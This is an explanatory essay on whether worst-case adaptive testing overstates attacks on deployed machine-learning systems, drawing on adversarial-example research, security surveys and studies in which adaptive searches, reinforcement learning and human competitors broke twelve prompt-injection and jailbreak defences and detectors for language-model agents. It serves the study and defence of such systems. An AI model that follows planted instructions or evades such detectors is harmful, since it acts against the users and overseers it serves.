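# Is worst-case adaptive evaluation too pessimistic for deployed machine learning systems?

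## What worst-case evaluation assumes about the attacker

Machine learning models decide which emails reach an inbox, which files a computer will run and which requests a chatbot will refuse. Some people have reasons to evade those decisions, so researchers test the models by attacking them. They usually assume the attacker knows exactly how the defence works and has enough computing power to beat it. Critics argue that hardly any attackers of real products have that much knowledge and computing power, so the test understates how well deployed systems hold up.

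One attack on a spam filter gives some support to both sides of the debate. The filter, sold by the company Proofpoint, was a classifier, a program that had learned from labelled messages to sort new ones into spam and legitimate mail. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, describe how outsiders got past it. The product left metadata in the emails it handled, which the outsiders used to build a copy of the filter (a substitute model). They prepared their attack on the copy, so they didn't need the original model, and then used the attack on the real filter (a transfer attack). But the filter was one part of a larger detection system whose other parts nobody had attacked, and Raff and colleagues rate the remaining risk as low.

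### Attacks and access

Inputs that fool a filter like this are called adversarial examples. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) uses the term for any input that an attacker has designed to cause a mistake. Most researchers use it more narrowly, for a slightly altered copy of an input that the model gets right. For images, they commonly allow no pixel to change by more than 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is about 8 of 256 brightness levels and too little for a person to notice. They write this limit as ε.

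To find such an alteration, an attacker can follow the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the input most increases the model's error. A standard method, projected gradient descent, repeats a single step, which Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, write as

$$x^{(t+1)} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\left(x^{(t)} + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x \mathcal{L}(x^{(t)}, y)\big)\right)$$

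Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss, which measures how wrong the model is about the true label $y$. The attacker moves every pixel by a small amount α in whichever direction raises the loss, clips the result to stay within ε of the original image, and repeats both steps, often hundreds or thousands of times.

Computing the gradient exactly requires the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. An attacker who has them has white-box access, while one with black-box access can only send inputs and see outputs. If those outputs include confidence scores, the attacker can use many queries to estimate the gradient or train a substitute model. An attacker who sees only the final decision has to keep changing the input and watch for the decision to change. Papers use the term "black-box" loosely. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, found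 one paper whose black-box attacker has no data resembling the target's, and another whose black-box attacker starts with ready-made models for the same task.

Language models are open to new kinds of attack that don't depend on small changes to an input. In a jailbreak, a user writes a prompt that gets the model to produce what its developer meant it to refuse. In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker, who is usually not the user, plants instructions in a web page, email or file, and the model follows them when it reads the text on someone else's behalf. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) is the latest edition of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy of all these attacks. According to the OECD's summary, it sorts them by the attacker's goals, capabilities, access and knowledge.

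### The standard in its authors' words

A threat model is a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can do. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) broke most of a batch of newly published defences for image classifiers and set out what a believable threat model must contain. They argue that the attacker should at least know the model's architecture (the layout of the network) and its training algorithm, and be able to query the model. They count the weights among the things a defender might keep secret, but they attacked with full access because the designers had claimed that their defences could withstand it.

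"On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness" sets no limit on the attacker's effort. It argues that restricting the attacker's computing power artificially, for instance to fewer than several thousand rounds of an attack, is meaningless. If breaking one defence takes a second and breaking another takes ten, it argues, the second is no more robust. That is hard to dispute for a factor of ten on the attacker's own machine. It is less clear that the argument carries over when every round is a query to somebody else's server, which costs money and may get the attacker noticed.

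Within those limits the attack has to be adaptive, meaning that the attacker designs it after the defence is complete and uses everything he knows about it. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) advise the designers of a defence to ask what attack could defeat it, and then show that every candidate fails. Running published attacks at their default settings is not enough, because their inventors tuned them against earlier defences. The advice follows Kerckhoffs's principle from cryptography, which holds that a system should stay secure even when an attacker knows everything about it except a replaceable key. Carlini and colleagues see no justification for studying an attacker who is unaware of the defence.

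Athalye and Carlini (2018), in *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, had already put this more bluntly. They examined two defences from a leading computer vision conference. One replaces random pixels with their neighbours and then smooths the picture; the other cleans the picture with a trained network before passing it to the classifier. The second defence's designers had claimed security only against attackers who do not know that the cleaning step exists. Athalye and Carlini call such security "not useful", since any serious attacker would consider that a defence might be in place. Their attacks reduced both classifiers to 0% accuracy. They defeated the cleaning network with standard projected gradient descent, run through the cleaner and the classifier together.

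This is a strong argument against assuming that the attacker is unaware of the defence, but it does not by itself show that testers should give the attacker the model's weights. Athalye and Carlini note that a black-box attacker may also know about the defence and lack only its exact parameters. To justify providing the weights, they report that in their experience defences that fail against white-box attacks tend to fail against black-box attacks too, a claim that experiments can check.

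Researchers have since applied the standard to language models with little change. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), which broke twelve defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, again calls for testing against the strongest possible attacker, with no artificial limit on the attacker's computing budget.

Carlini and colleagues do not treat security as the only purpose of such tests. They give three reasons for measuring robustness:

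- Someone may want to stop a real adversary.
- Someone may want to know how badly a system could fail by accident. Random testing is poor at this: if a system fails once in a billion cases, a million random trials have a chance of about $1-(1-10^{-9})^{10^6} \approx 0.1\%$ of catching a single failure. An attacker who searches for failures on purpose may find one quickly.
- Someone may want to compare machines with people, who do not lose their grip on a picture when a few pixels change.

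The reason for an evaluation affects how it is done. They write that a team protecting a spam detector from people who cannot reach the underlying model will run a very different evaluation from a team measuring the worst-case robustness of a self-driving car's vision. They add that both evaluations should include adaptive attacks, because both teams need a sense of the maximum vulnerability. For the spam detector, this leaves open whether the maximum is over all attacks or only those available to someone without access to the model.

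### The standard as a formula

Write $\mathcal{A}$ for the set of all attacks that the threat model allows, each of which turns an input $x$ into an altered input $a(x)$. The robust accuracy of a model $f$ is then

$$\mathrm{RA}(f,\mathcal{A}) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\,\min_{a \in \mathcal{A}} \mathbf{1}\{f(a(x)) = y\}\right]$$

The term in brackets is 1 if the model classifies the input correctly under every allowed attack and 0 if even one attack causes an error. The expectation averages this value over inputs.

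The minimum is taken inside the average because an attacker can choose a different attack for each image. Athalye and colleagues advise testers to pick the best attack for each image separately before taking the mean. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that one attack fools images 1 to 5 out of ten and another fools images 4 to 8. Either attack alone leaves an accuracy of 50%. An attacker who can choose between them fools eight images, so the robust accuracy is 20%.

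Nobody can try every attack in $\mathcal{A}$. Gilmer and colleagues point out that computing this quantity exactly is NP-hard in general, even for small pixel changes, so no known method does it efficiently for every network. Testers therefore run the attacks they can think of. A published "worst-case" score reflects only the strongest attacks found so far, so the reported robust accuracy can be too high but not too low. The test is also milder than its name suggests because it averages over inputs. In the usual image test, the attacker has to start from a randomly drawn picture, whereas a spammer can write any message that carries his advertisement.

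The size of $\mathcal{A}$ depends on five assumptions the tester makes about the attacker. A real attacker may satisfy only some of them.

| Assumption | Where it comes from | What it would mean for a spammer |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the design | The minimum that Athalye and colleagues set; Kerckhoffs's principle | He knows what kind of model the filter uses and how its maker trained it |
| Access to gradients | Designers' own claims of white-box robustness; the guidance of Carlini and colleagues, which covers white-box tests only | He has a copy of the filter's weights |
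| Unlimited queries | Query access is part of the minimum, with no number attached; a private copy removes any limit | He can try out millions of drafts and nobody blocks him |
| Unlimited effort | The rule against artificial limits on computing power | Hardware, time and skill are no obstacle to him |
| A motive to tailor the attack | The definition of an adaptive attack | Beating this one filter is worth more to him than moving on to an easier target |

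The assumption that the attacker has a motive is the least supported of the five. Carlini and colleagues reasonably expect attacks wherever people stand to gain from a system's misbehaviour, but in a footnote they doubt that anyone has much financial reason to make self-driving cars misread road signs.

Dropping an assumption removes attacks from the set. If $\mathcal{B}$ is a subset of $\mathcal{A}$, the minimum runs over fewer attacks, so $\mathrm{RA}(f,\mathcal{B}) \geq \mathrm{RA}(f,\mathcal{A})$. The critics are therefore right that a weaker attacker never lowers a defence's score, but how much the score rises must be measured separately for each assumption. Published results sometimes violate the inequality, for instance when a defence appears to hold up better against white-box than against black-box attacks. Gilmer and colleagues call this hardness inversion and read it as a sign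 that the tester executed the stronger attack badly.

Some researchers now report results for worst-case and realistic attackers separately. *Composable Trust for Language Models* (2026) tests a defence against prompt injection on a white-box attacker, labelled the worst case, and on one who sees only outputs, labelled realistic. The defence held in 87% of cases against both, but the interval around each figure runs from 70% to 95%, so a test of that size could easily have missed a real difference.

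### The critics

Gilmer and colleagues surveyed more than fifty papers on defences against small alterations and concluded that most of them study "toy games" unconnected with any specific security concern. They found no compelling real case in which an attacker needs the altered input to be indistinguishable from the original. Apruzzese and colleagues, several of whom work in industry, argue that real attackers use simple tricks and weigh the resources an attack requires against its benefits. Raff and colleagues call white-box attacks generally impractical, since anyone with that much access to a company's systems probably has easier ways to do damage, and they advise most firms against paying for robust models. Eykholt and colleagues object that the threat model of Athalye and colleagues isolates the model from the system around it, so a defence must be almost perfect without help from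 passwords, monitoring or rate limits. They describe that threat model as direct and unrestricted access, which is more than the 2018 minimum requires, but it fairly describes how people usually run the test.

Not all of these complaints imply that the test is too pessimistic. Gilmer and colleagues object in large part that it limits the attacker to tiny changes, a restriction no real attacker would follow. An evaluation can give the attacker both too much knowledge and too little freedom, and correcting both might raise or lower the score.

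Apruzzese and colleagues also read all 88 papers on attacking or defending machine learning that the four leading computer security conferences published from 2019 to 2021. Of these, 63% ran their evaluations on image data and only 5% on malware, phishing or intrusion detection. Neural networks were the only kind of model in 89%. Just 20% experimented on a real machine learning system, and 27% did not mention economics. These figures are good evidence that researchers had mostly studied things other than the products that people attack for money. They don't show that those products would survive a determined attacker, because so few of the papers tested them. The data also end in 2021, before public chatbots gave researchers a commercial system that anyone could probe.

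Another review of the security literature made nearly the opposite complaint. Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020), in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, examined 30 papers that apply machine learning to security problems. They found that more than half used a threat model that was at least partly inappropriate, by which they mean that it left out attacks on the learning itself. They recommend assuming an adaptive adversary in most cases and focusing on white-box attacks where possible. Fabio Pierazzi is an author of both reviews.

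Ian Goodfellow also worked on both sides of the debate, as a co-author of the critique by Gilmer and colleagues and of the guidance by Carlini and colleagues. In the guidance, they concede that limits on pixel changes do not match real threats very well. They defend such limits as a well-defined exercise because a model that fails even under them will almost certainly fail against less restricted attackers. In his 2021 talk *Adversarial attacks that matter*, Carlini urged fellow researchers to attack real systems with realistic threat models. His examples were content filters, malware detectors and ad blockers, where the attacker has few queries or almost none and does not know what model the system uses.

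### Testing a claim and deciding on deployment

These views are all compatible because the dispute often merges the question of whether a defence is as robust as claimed with the question of whether a system is safe enough to deploy.

Athalye and colleagues give an example of a complete claim: 90% accuracy under changes of at most 0.031 per pixel, when the attacker has full white-box access. This claim covers every attack in $\mathcal{A}$, so a single attack that pushes accuracy down to 40% refutes it, even if no criminal would have gone to the trouble. Carlini and colleagues insist that an attack that exceeds the stated limits does not refute the claim, though it may teach people something useful.

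Deciding whether to deploy a system requires information that robust accuracy doesn't provide. Raff and colleagues define a company's exposure as the probability of an attack multiplied by its cost, and robust accuracy measures neither. Gilmer and colleagues observe that companies often deploy malware detectors knowing that a motivated attacker can fool them. Such a detector could be useful even with a worst-case score of zero, because it still catches known malware from unsophisticated authors or helps to route suspicious files to the right analyst. A classifier could also be perfectly robust to changes of 8 brightness levels and still give little protection against image spam, because spammers compose those images from scratch.

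Apruzzese and colleagues make a similar distinction. They write that it is appropriate for researchers to assume attackers with perfect knowledge, but that a company has to pay for its security evaluations and may reasonably deal with the more common threats first. A product may still be safe even if one of its defences has been broken. Nor does an absence of recorded attacks show that a defence works, since perhaps nobody has tried to break it.

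The answer to the deployment question can also change while the model stays the same. Raff and colleagues expect that as a company closes its easier points of entry, attacking the model will eventually become the easiest option left. They think governments, banks, and firms that supply models for their customers' products should already treat robustness as a primary concern.

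## How defences score against fixed and adaptive attacks

Designers of defences for language models often test them on a fixed set of attacks, usually prompts that other people wrote against earlier models. This set is a small part of the attacks in $\mathcal{A}$, so a defence's score on it doesn't show how much lower its true robust accuracy is. The gap is likely to be large when the designers knew the attacks in advance, because they may have trained the defence on those attacks or adjusted it until the attacks failed.

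A fixed test can greatly understate a model's vulnerability, as results for OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini show. In AgentDojo, a benchmark for indirect prompt injection, a language model does office work with simulated email, calendar and chat tools. The benchmark's standard planted instruction never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even with no added defence, but an automated attacker that kept revising the instruction succeeded in 75% of cases.

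Both figures come from *The Attacker Moves Second*, which Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and twelve colleagues at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations published in October 2025. The paper contains the best evidence for applying the worst-case standard to language models.

### Twelve defences under attack

The defences that Nasr and colleagues attacked work in four ways:

- Three change the prompt. Spotlighting marks the text that the model should trust, Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, and RPO adds wording that its designers optimised against known jailbreaks.
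- Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign train the model on examples of attacks.
- Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor add a separate detector that flags suspicious text.
- Data Sentinel and MELON run a hidden check that the attacker is not supposed to know about.

The team used four kinds of attack. The first used gradients to guide the search for an attack. The second used reinforcement learning to reward a language model for writing attacks that came closer to working. The third was an automated search in which a language model rewrote the most promising earlier attempts, with up to 800 queries per case. The fourth came from a public competition in which more than 500 people took part.

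Most of the defences' designers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. Against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, the success rate rose from as low as 1% with AgentDojo's fixed attacks to above 95% with adaptive ones. Against MetaSecAlign, it rose from 2% to 96%. The adaptive attacks succeeded every time against Circuit Breakers, StruQ and Data Sentinel. PIGuard did best, with an attack success rate of 71%.

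The study considers white-box attackers and two kinds of black-box attacker, those who see output probabilities and those who see only the finished output. Gradients mattered little. The team used them only against RPO, where they succeeded in 96% of cases, compared with 98% for reinforcement learning. Attacks without gradients broke the other eleven defences, although some of them used output probabilities or a detector's confidence score. So a defender could not have dismissed these results because real attackers lack the weights.

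The headline figures hide large differences between models. These are the study's AgentDojo results for two of them, with the median number of queries that the search needed when it succeeded:

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro: fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro: adaptive search | Median queries | GPT-5 Mini: fixed attack | GPT-5 Mini: adaptive search | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 0% | 75% | 58 |
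| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 14 | 0% | 47% | 73.5 |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 14 | 0% | 69% | 38 |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 0% | 81% | 81 |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 0% | 75% | 45 |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 0% | 49% | 82 |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 0% | 56% | 76 |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 20 | 0% | 71% | 110 |

Spotlighting hardly helped Gemini even against the fixed attack. The 1% figure matches a run in which the team added Spotlighting to MetaSecAlign, a model already trained to resist injection. On GPT-5 Mini, the fixed attack's results did not distinguish the defences from one another or from no defence, while the adaptive search reached success rates from 47% to 81%.

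Some of these differences suggest that a defence helped. Spotlighting cut the search's success on GPT-5 Mini from 75% to 47%, which is hard to reconcile with the team's conclusion that prompting defences offer no improvement over an undefended model. The team believes that a larger budget would break GPT-5 Mini too, but did not test this. Each rate comes from at most 80 cases and apparently a single run of a search whose results vary considerably, so a difference of ten percentage points may be due to chance. PIGuard scored well, but it also reduced the share of ordinary tasks that Gemini completed from 74% to 39%.

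### What secrecy was worth to MELON

MELON runs the assistant twice, first with the user's request and then with a hidden request to summarise what its tools returned. If both runs make any of the same tool calls, those calls probably come from instructions planted in what the tools returned, so MELON raises an alarm. The check works best if the attacker does not know about the second run.

Nasr and colleagues tested how much the attacker's knowledge of MELON matters, using Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. When the attacker knew nothing about MELON, their search still succeeded in 76% of cases, because it found by chance injections that worked only in the first run. The success rate rose to 95% when the attacker had full knowledge of MELON's paper and code.

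Without any defence, the search succeeded every time. MELON therefore blocked 24% of attacks while it was secret and 5% once the attacker knew about it, so secrecy accounted for about four-fifths of its protection. That supports the critics' claim that a test with full knowledge can understate how well a secret defence performs. But attackers who knew nothing about MELON still succeeded about three-quarters of the time, so secrecy could not have made it safe against someone with hundreds of tries. The study doesn't show how much secrecy would help against someone with only five tries.

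An experiment on medical systems built from several language models suggests that an attacker can gain more by learning from failed attempts than by knowing how the defence works. *The Model Knows Better* (2026) tested a defence that checks each interpretation of a case against the patient's observations. Attacks written with knowledge of the defence reached their target in 3–14% of cases, down from 19–52% when the systems were undefended. A second attacker, who didn't know about the defence but could rewrite the planted text after every answer, succeeded in 27–35% of cases, down from 54–84%. The comparison is rough, because the second attacker was also much stronger against the undefended systems. Neither attacker had both advantages.

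### People and automated search

The competition offered $20,000 in prizes. Participants wrote text for an AgentDojo scenario, watched the assistant's reasoning and tool calls as it ran, and tried again. They did not know which model they were attacking or whether it had a defence.

In each of the 29 scenarios that both people and the automated search attempted, at least one person succeeded, while the search succeeded in 20 (69%). This comparison favours the people, since up to 500 of them tried each scenario and the search had a single run. Only three participants attempted all 29. One succeeded in 75%, about two scenarios more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search. Nasr and colleagues also caution that people put more effort into some scenarios than others.

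Counting a defence as broken when anyone succeeds is reasonable if one success can spread to every other attacker, but it is a poor measure of a single attacker's chances. In the competition's records of individual submissions, 11.1% of those against Gemini 2.5 Pro in its reasoning mode succeeded with no defence, and only 0.4% succeeded with MELON. If every try had the same chance, an attacker would need about 9 tries on average with no defence and 250 with MELON. MELON would therefore be a considerable obstacle for an attacker who gets caught after 20 tries.

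However, MELON made no clear difference for GPT-5 on its low reasoning setting, where the attack success rate went from 1.9% to 2.4%. Submissions against Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded more often with PromptGuard (23.8%) than without it (9.3%). The filter is unlikely to have helped the attackers, so the rise is probably due to who took part and how much they had practised. The records show that MELON sometimes made successful attacks much rarer, but they are too uneven to measure by how much.

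### What the study did not measure

Nasr and colleagues say they set out to study only whether each defence is effective, not how hard it is to break. In their view, a defence that a GPU cluster can break in 24 hours does not provide real security in the cryptographer's sense. A company might still want a defence that takes every attacker a day on such a cluster to break. Median query counts give a hint of the effort involved, rising from 13 with no defence to 46 with PIGuard on Gemini, and from 58 to 110 with MELON on GPT-5 Mini. These medians exclude cases where the search never succeeded, so they understate how much work a defence can create for an attacker.

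The attackers also had advantages that a deployed product might deny them. In the search against the detectors, they could see each detector's confidence score as well as its verdict. They could also see how the assistant responded to each attempt, whereas someone who plants text in a stranger's inbox often could not. They could make hundreds of attempts without losing an account. The study doesn't show how far the success rates would fall without these advantages.

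It also left out an important type of defence. Systems such as CaMeL fix a plan of action before the assistant reads any untrusted text, so planted instructions cannot add steps. The team skipped them because the attack was bound to fail in most of the chosen scenarios, and noted that such systems suit only a limited set of tasks. The finding that none of the 12 defences survived therefore applies to defences that mostly depend on a model recognising or ignoring an attack.

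*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (April 2026) used an automated attacker that changed its strategy over hundreds of rounds to extract secrets from a model. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The one that held used ordinary code to check each response before the user saw it, and it leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. If those attacks were a random sample of all possible attacks, the true leak rate would be below about $3/15{,}000 = 0.02\%$ with 95% confidence. They were not, so a new kind of attack might do better. Checking a response for a known secret is also probably easier than deciding whether an email should go out.

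In mid-2026, it was not known whether defences that control an assistant's actions would hold up as well. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes testing CaMeL and a similar system, Progent, against an attacker who knows their rules. It calls the outcome unknown and warns that the field may be repeating its mistake if these defences fail as the earlier ones did.

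### Later tests with weaker and stronger attackers

Other researchers have found smaller gaps between fixed and adaptive attacks. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, tested seven defences, five of them from the AgentDojo comparison above, on two small models. They averaged the success rates of the most successful attack on each defence. On Qwen3-4B the average was 21.7% for fixed attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones, and on Llama 3.1 8B the gap was 11.5 points. PIGuard, MELON and MetaSecAlign looked strong under fixed attacks, but the success rate of adaptive attacks against them reached 50%.

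Even these gaps may partly reflect how the cases were chosen. He and colleagues ran the fixed attacks on 420 cases but, to save money, ran the adaptive ones on 40 that they had selected as vulnerable. They also propose a defence that trains the model to reason about whether its next action serves the user's request. Six adaptive attacks each succeeded less than 10% of the time against it. This is a better kind of evidence than a score on fixed attacks, but it comes from the defence's designers, and a stronger attacker could succeed more often.

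*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) reports that fixed attacks had stopped working on leading models by mid-2025. By autumn 2026, human-written attacks from the GraySwan Arena, a public competition, succeeded less than 1% of the time when transferred to recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude. These low success rates do not show that prompt injection was nearly solved, because attackers have also become stronger.

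The team at Google DeepMind then built an attacker from many AI agents that share notes and compare their best attempts. In 100 simulated scenarios, its strongest versions could get even the most resistant models to follow planted instructions. Every target became easier to attack as the attacker's model became more capable. Adaptive scores can therefore go out of date too, because a defence that withstands one year's adaptive attackers may fall to the next year's. The only such attacker with openly available code that the team could find had very low success even on older models, so a designer who used it for an adaptive test could learn almost nothing about how well a defence works.

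These results don't directly measure the risk to Gemini's users. Kurakin and colleagues switched off the protections that surround the Gemini models. They also had the attacker aim for random, mostly harmless tool calls, to test whether a model follows planted instructions at all. A model that obeys a planted request to log someone's vital signs might still refuse one to send out their passwords. But the team argues that an attacker could chain harmless-looking steps into a harmful action.

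### The objection that partial defences get no credit

Eykholt and colleagues argue that the worst-case standard has made reviewers too suspicious of new defences. They say a defence must withstand any attack a reviewer can imagine, as well as existing ones, and that researchers lose the motivation to improve defences that fall short. They describe two papers that a leading machine learning conference rejected in 2020. One reviewer dismissed a defence as a clever way of hiding gradients that merely made attacks harder to design. Another asked for an adaptive evaluation, although the designers had already done one. The designers asked how to strengthen it and got no answer.

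Eykholt and colleagues say that reviewers are less strict with attack papers. Their example is an attack that assumes a doctor or nurse has white-box access to the system that flags suspicious access to hospital records. They also count the evasion papers that two major security conferences accepted in 2023, and find 21 on attacks and only 4 on defences. The count does not establish that reviewers are unfair, since it leaves out how many defence papers they rejected and how many of those defences worked. Eykholt and colleagues do not judge whether the two rejected defences were any good.

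The objection applies more to how people sometimes read an adaptive test than to the test itself. Nasr and colleagues hold that a defence cannot be considered robust if it fails against any attack of the kind they describe. By that standard, neither PIGuard, which stopped 29% of attacks on Gemini, nor StruQ, which stopped none, is robust. Yet they concede that detectors are easy to deploy and can block some unsophisticated or opportunistic attacks, which makes them a "useful—but limited" part of a broader defence. The adaptive test also revealed the difference between PIGuard and StruQ, and a tester can report such a difference without requiring a defence to stop every determined attacker.

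In *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) also accept that newer models are generally harder to attack, and that complex and secretive defences have clearly protected users. But they think this progress is in average cases, and that the worst case has barely improved. They worry that secrecy prevents outsiders from finding out which kind of progress a company has made.

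Sabre shows why a partial defence still needs an adaptive test. A paper accepted by a major security conference in 2024 claimed that Sabre, which cleans an image before it reaches the classifier, cut the success rate of the best attacks on a standard set of small images from 29% to 11%. In *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, Carlini (2024) traced this result to the evaluation code, which replaced a useful gradient with a poor estimate and so sent the attacks in the wrong direction. When he changed one line, Sabre's accuracy under attack fell to 0%.

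Sabre's designers then released three revised versions of the code. Carlini broke each with another tiny change. For his second result on the small images, he used a model he had trained himself, because the designers had not supplied theirs. Against the fourth version, reversing the direction of the attack's steps brought accuracy down to 4%, below random guessing. In the original paper, Sabre was 84% accurate on recordings of spoken commands without an attack and 96% accurate under one, which was a warning sign. The designers replied that Sabre filters more strongly when it detects more noise, so attacked inputs could come out cleaner than ordinary ones.

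Much of the disagreement was about the word "adaptive". The designers had claimed that Sabre was about as robust to adaptive attacks as to weak ones. By "adaptive" they meant attacks that pick the best existing method for each input, and they considered attacks designed specifically against Sabre outside the paper's scope. Carlini answered that the term has a standard meaning, and that hundreds of papers already offer robustness to a fixed list of attacks. He is right that readers would have misunderstood the claim. Reviewers accepted Sabre on a white-box claim that turned out to be false, so this was not a case of a modest defence being held to an impossible standard.

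The two sides also draw different lessons from AI-Guardian, another flawed defence that the conference had accepted the year before. Carlini cites it as evidence that reviewers let badly tested defences through. Eykholt and colleagues argue that it shows the value of publishing imperfect work, because AI-Guardian's designers later improved it with the people who had attacked it.

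## Keeping the model and its defence secret

Keeping MELON secret did not stop most attacks on it, but other secrets might offer more protection. A company can hide its model's weights, its training data, the kind of model it uses or the fact that it has a defence at all. Testers who follow the worst-case standard usually assume the attacker knows all of these, and they justify this with arguments from cryptography.

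### Why cryptographers can publish their designs

In 1883 the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs listed requirements for a military cipher. The system should not need to be secret, so that it could fall into enemy hands without trouble. Correspondents should be able to remember the key without notes and change it whenever they liked. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, shortened the first requirement in 1949 to "the enemy knows the system". Both men were telling designers what to plan for, not claiming that the enemy always knows the system. American officials later planned the same way. One told the researcher Steven Bellovin that his centre assumed the first unit of any new device went straight to the Kremlin.

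Designers can make this assumption because a key is small and easy to replace. A key for AES, a widely used cipher, can be as short as 128 bits, which allows about $3.4 \times 10^{38}$ different keys. If one leaks, the correspondents can generate another in a fraction of a second, and knowing the old key doesn't help an attacker guess the new one. With a good cipher, an eavesdropper also learns nothing useful about the key, however many messages they collect. The rest of the system can be public, so outsiders can look for mistakes in it.

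A model's weights make a poor secret key. A language model with 7 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 14 gigabytes, and replacing those weights means training the model again. Even retraining may not stop an attacker, because models trained for the same task tend to share weaknesses, so an attack prepared on the old model may well work on the new one. Each answer also reveals a little about how the model classifies its inputs.

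Random numbers are much easier to replace than weights, and some defences rely on drawing fresh ones. One of the two defences that Athalye and Carlini reduced to 0% accuracy replaced pixels at random.

### Obscurity as a delay

A poor key can still slow an attacker down. In *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* (2002), Ross Anderson argued that whether this makes a system safer depends on who else is slowed down. He compared open systems, whose source code anyone can read, with closed ones, and concluded that under ideal conditions the two are equally secure.

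His model treats security flaws as bugs that people find by random testing and then remove. Bug $i$ survives $t$ hours of testing with probability $e^{-E_i t}$, so the easy bugs go first. In a large system, the rate at which further testing exposes flaws falls roughly as $K/t$, where $K$ depends on how good the code was to begin with. Now suppose that hiding the source code makes every bug λ times harder to find. If this slows only the attacker, his rate of success falls to $K/\lambda t$. But if the defender's testers have worked under the same handicap, their $t$ hours were worth only $t/\lambda$ and they have left more bugs behind. The two effects cancel:

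$$\frac{1}{\lambda}\cdot\frac{K}{t/\lambda} = \frac{K}{t}$$

A vendor's staff can read the source code. Anderson expected this to matter little, because dozens of employees might test a product for a year before tens of thousands of users tried it without the code. The users' combined effort would soon outweigh the employees', even with a λ of 100.

In machine learning, secrecy probably helps defenders more than openness does. A company's testers hold the weights and can run gradient attacks automatically, so outside users may never match them at finding flaws. Anderson's model also assumes that whoever finds a flaw can get it removed. Nobody knows how to do that reliably for adversarial examples, since training a model to resist one attack often leaves it open to the next. If defenders cannot fix the flaws that outsiders find, publishing the weights helps attackers more than defenders.

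However, one of Anderson's exceptions to his own result suggests that secrecy may not delay an attacker for long. He imagines a system with a million bugs, each of which would take a billion hours of testing to find. An attacker needs only one and will find it after about 1,000 hours. A defender who spends a million hours will find about 1,000 bugs, leaving 99.9% of them in place. A classifier is in a similar position, because each image has a vast number of possible alterations and the attacker needs only one that works. Hiding the weights multiplies the attacker's 1,000 hours by λ. The argument for secrecy as one layer among several therefore depends on the size of λ, which has to be measured by experiment.

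The argument against relying on secrecy comes partly from how vendors behave. Anderson's team had often seen security vendors keep quiet about bugs and send out a fix only when publicity forced them to. One vendor spent an entire nine-month grace period arguing about which department was to blame. Secrecy makes such behaviour easier, because customers can't check claims about a defence they can't see. Any delay that secrecy imposes on attackers also ends once one person publishes the weights, because λ then falls to 1 for everybody, and the company can't replace the weights the way it would replace a key.

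### What outsiders can reach

Critics of the worst-case standard had long said that attackers rarely have the model's weights, but they had few figures to support this. For *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2024), Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues surveyed 271 people who work on AI in industry between April and July 2023 and asked what a third party could access. The rows below don't add up to 100% because some participants skipped a question or gave another answer.

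| Part of the system | Open to third parties | Not accessible |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 7.7% | 75.5% |
| The training data | 6.6% | 71.6% |
| Sending inputs to the model | 39.5% | 48.1% |
| Seeing the model's outputs | 49.1% | 37% |

The largest group of participants, 32.8%, let outsiders send inputs and see outputs but gave them neither the model nor its training data. Another 25.1% gave outsiders no access, and 1.8% gave them access to everything.

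Grosse and colleagues then compared these answers with what each kind of attack requires. White-box evasion requires access to the model and a way to send it inputs, and 4.1% of participants reported a system that allowed this. For black-box evasion, the figure was 34.6%. The team concludes that research is "often too generous with the attacker". This is good evidence for the critics on access to weights. But if black-box attacks work well, it should not reassure the third of participants whose systems take inputs from strangers.

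Some of the reported secrecy also gives less protection than it seems to. Almost half of the participants (48.1%) fine-tuned a third-party model, meaning they trained it further on their own data, and only 24.3% used no third-party model. If the original is public, an attacker can download a model similar to the secret one. Companies also didn't seem to choose secrecy for security reasons. Grosse and colleagues found no significant correlation between what participants knew about AI security and how much access outsiders had, and they suspect that access depends on the business model or the application.

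These answers are self-reported and cover only the channels that participants knew about, so someone whose product was leaking its scores unnoticed would have reported them as secret. A quarter of participants skipped at least one of the four access questions but still count in the totals, so the true shares may be somewhat higher. The survey did not target people who worked only with services such as ChatGPT, so it provides little evidence about chatbots.

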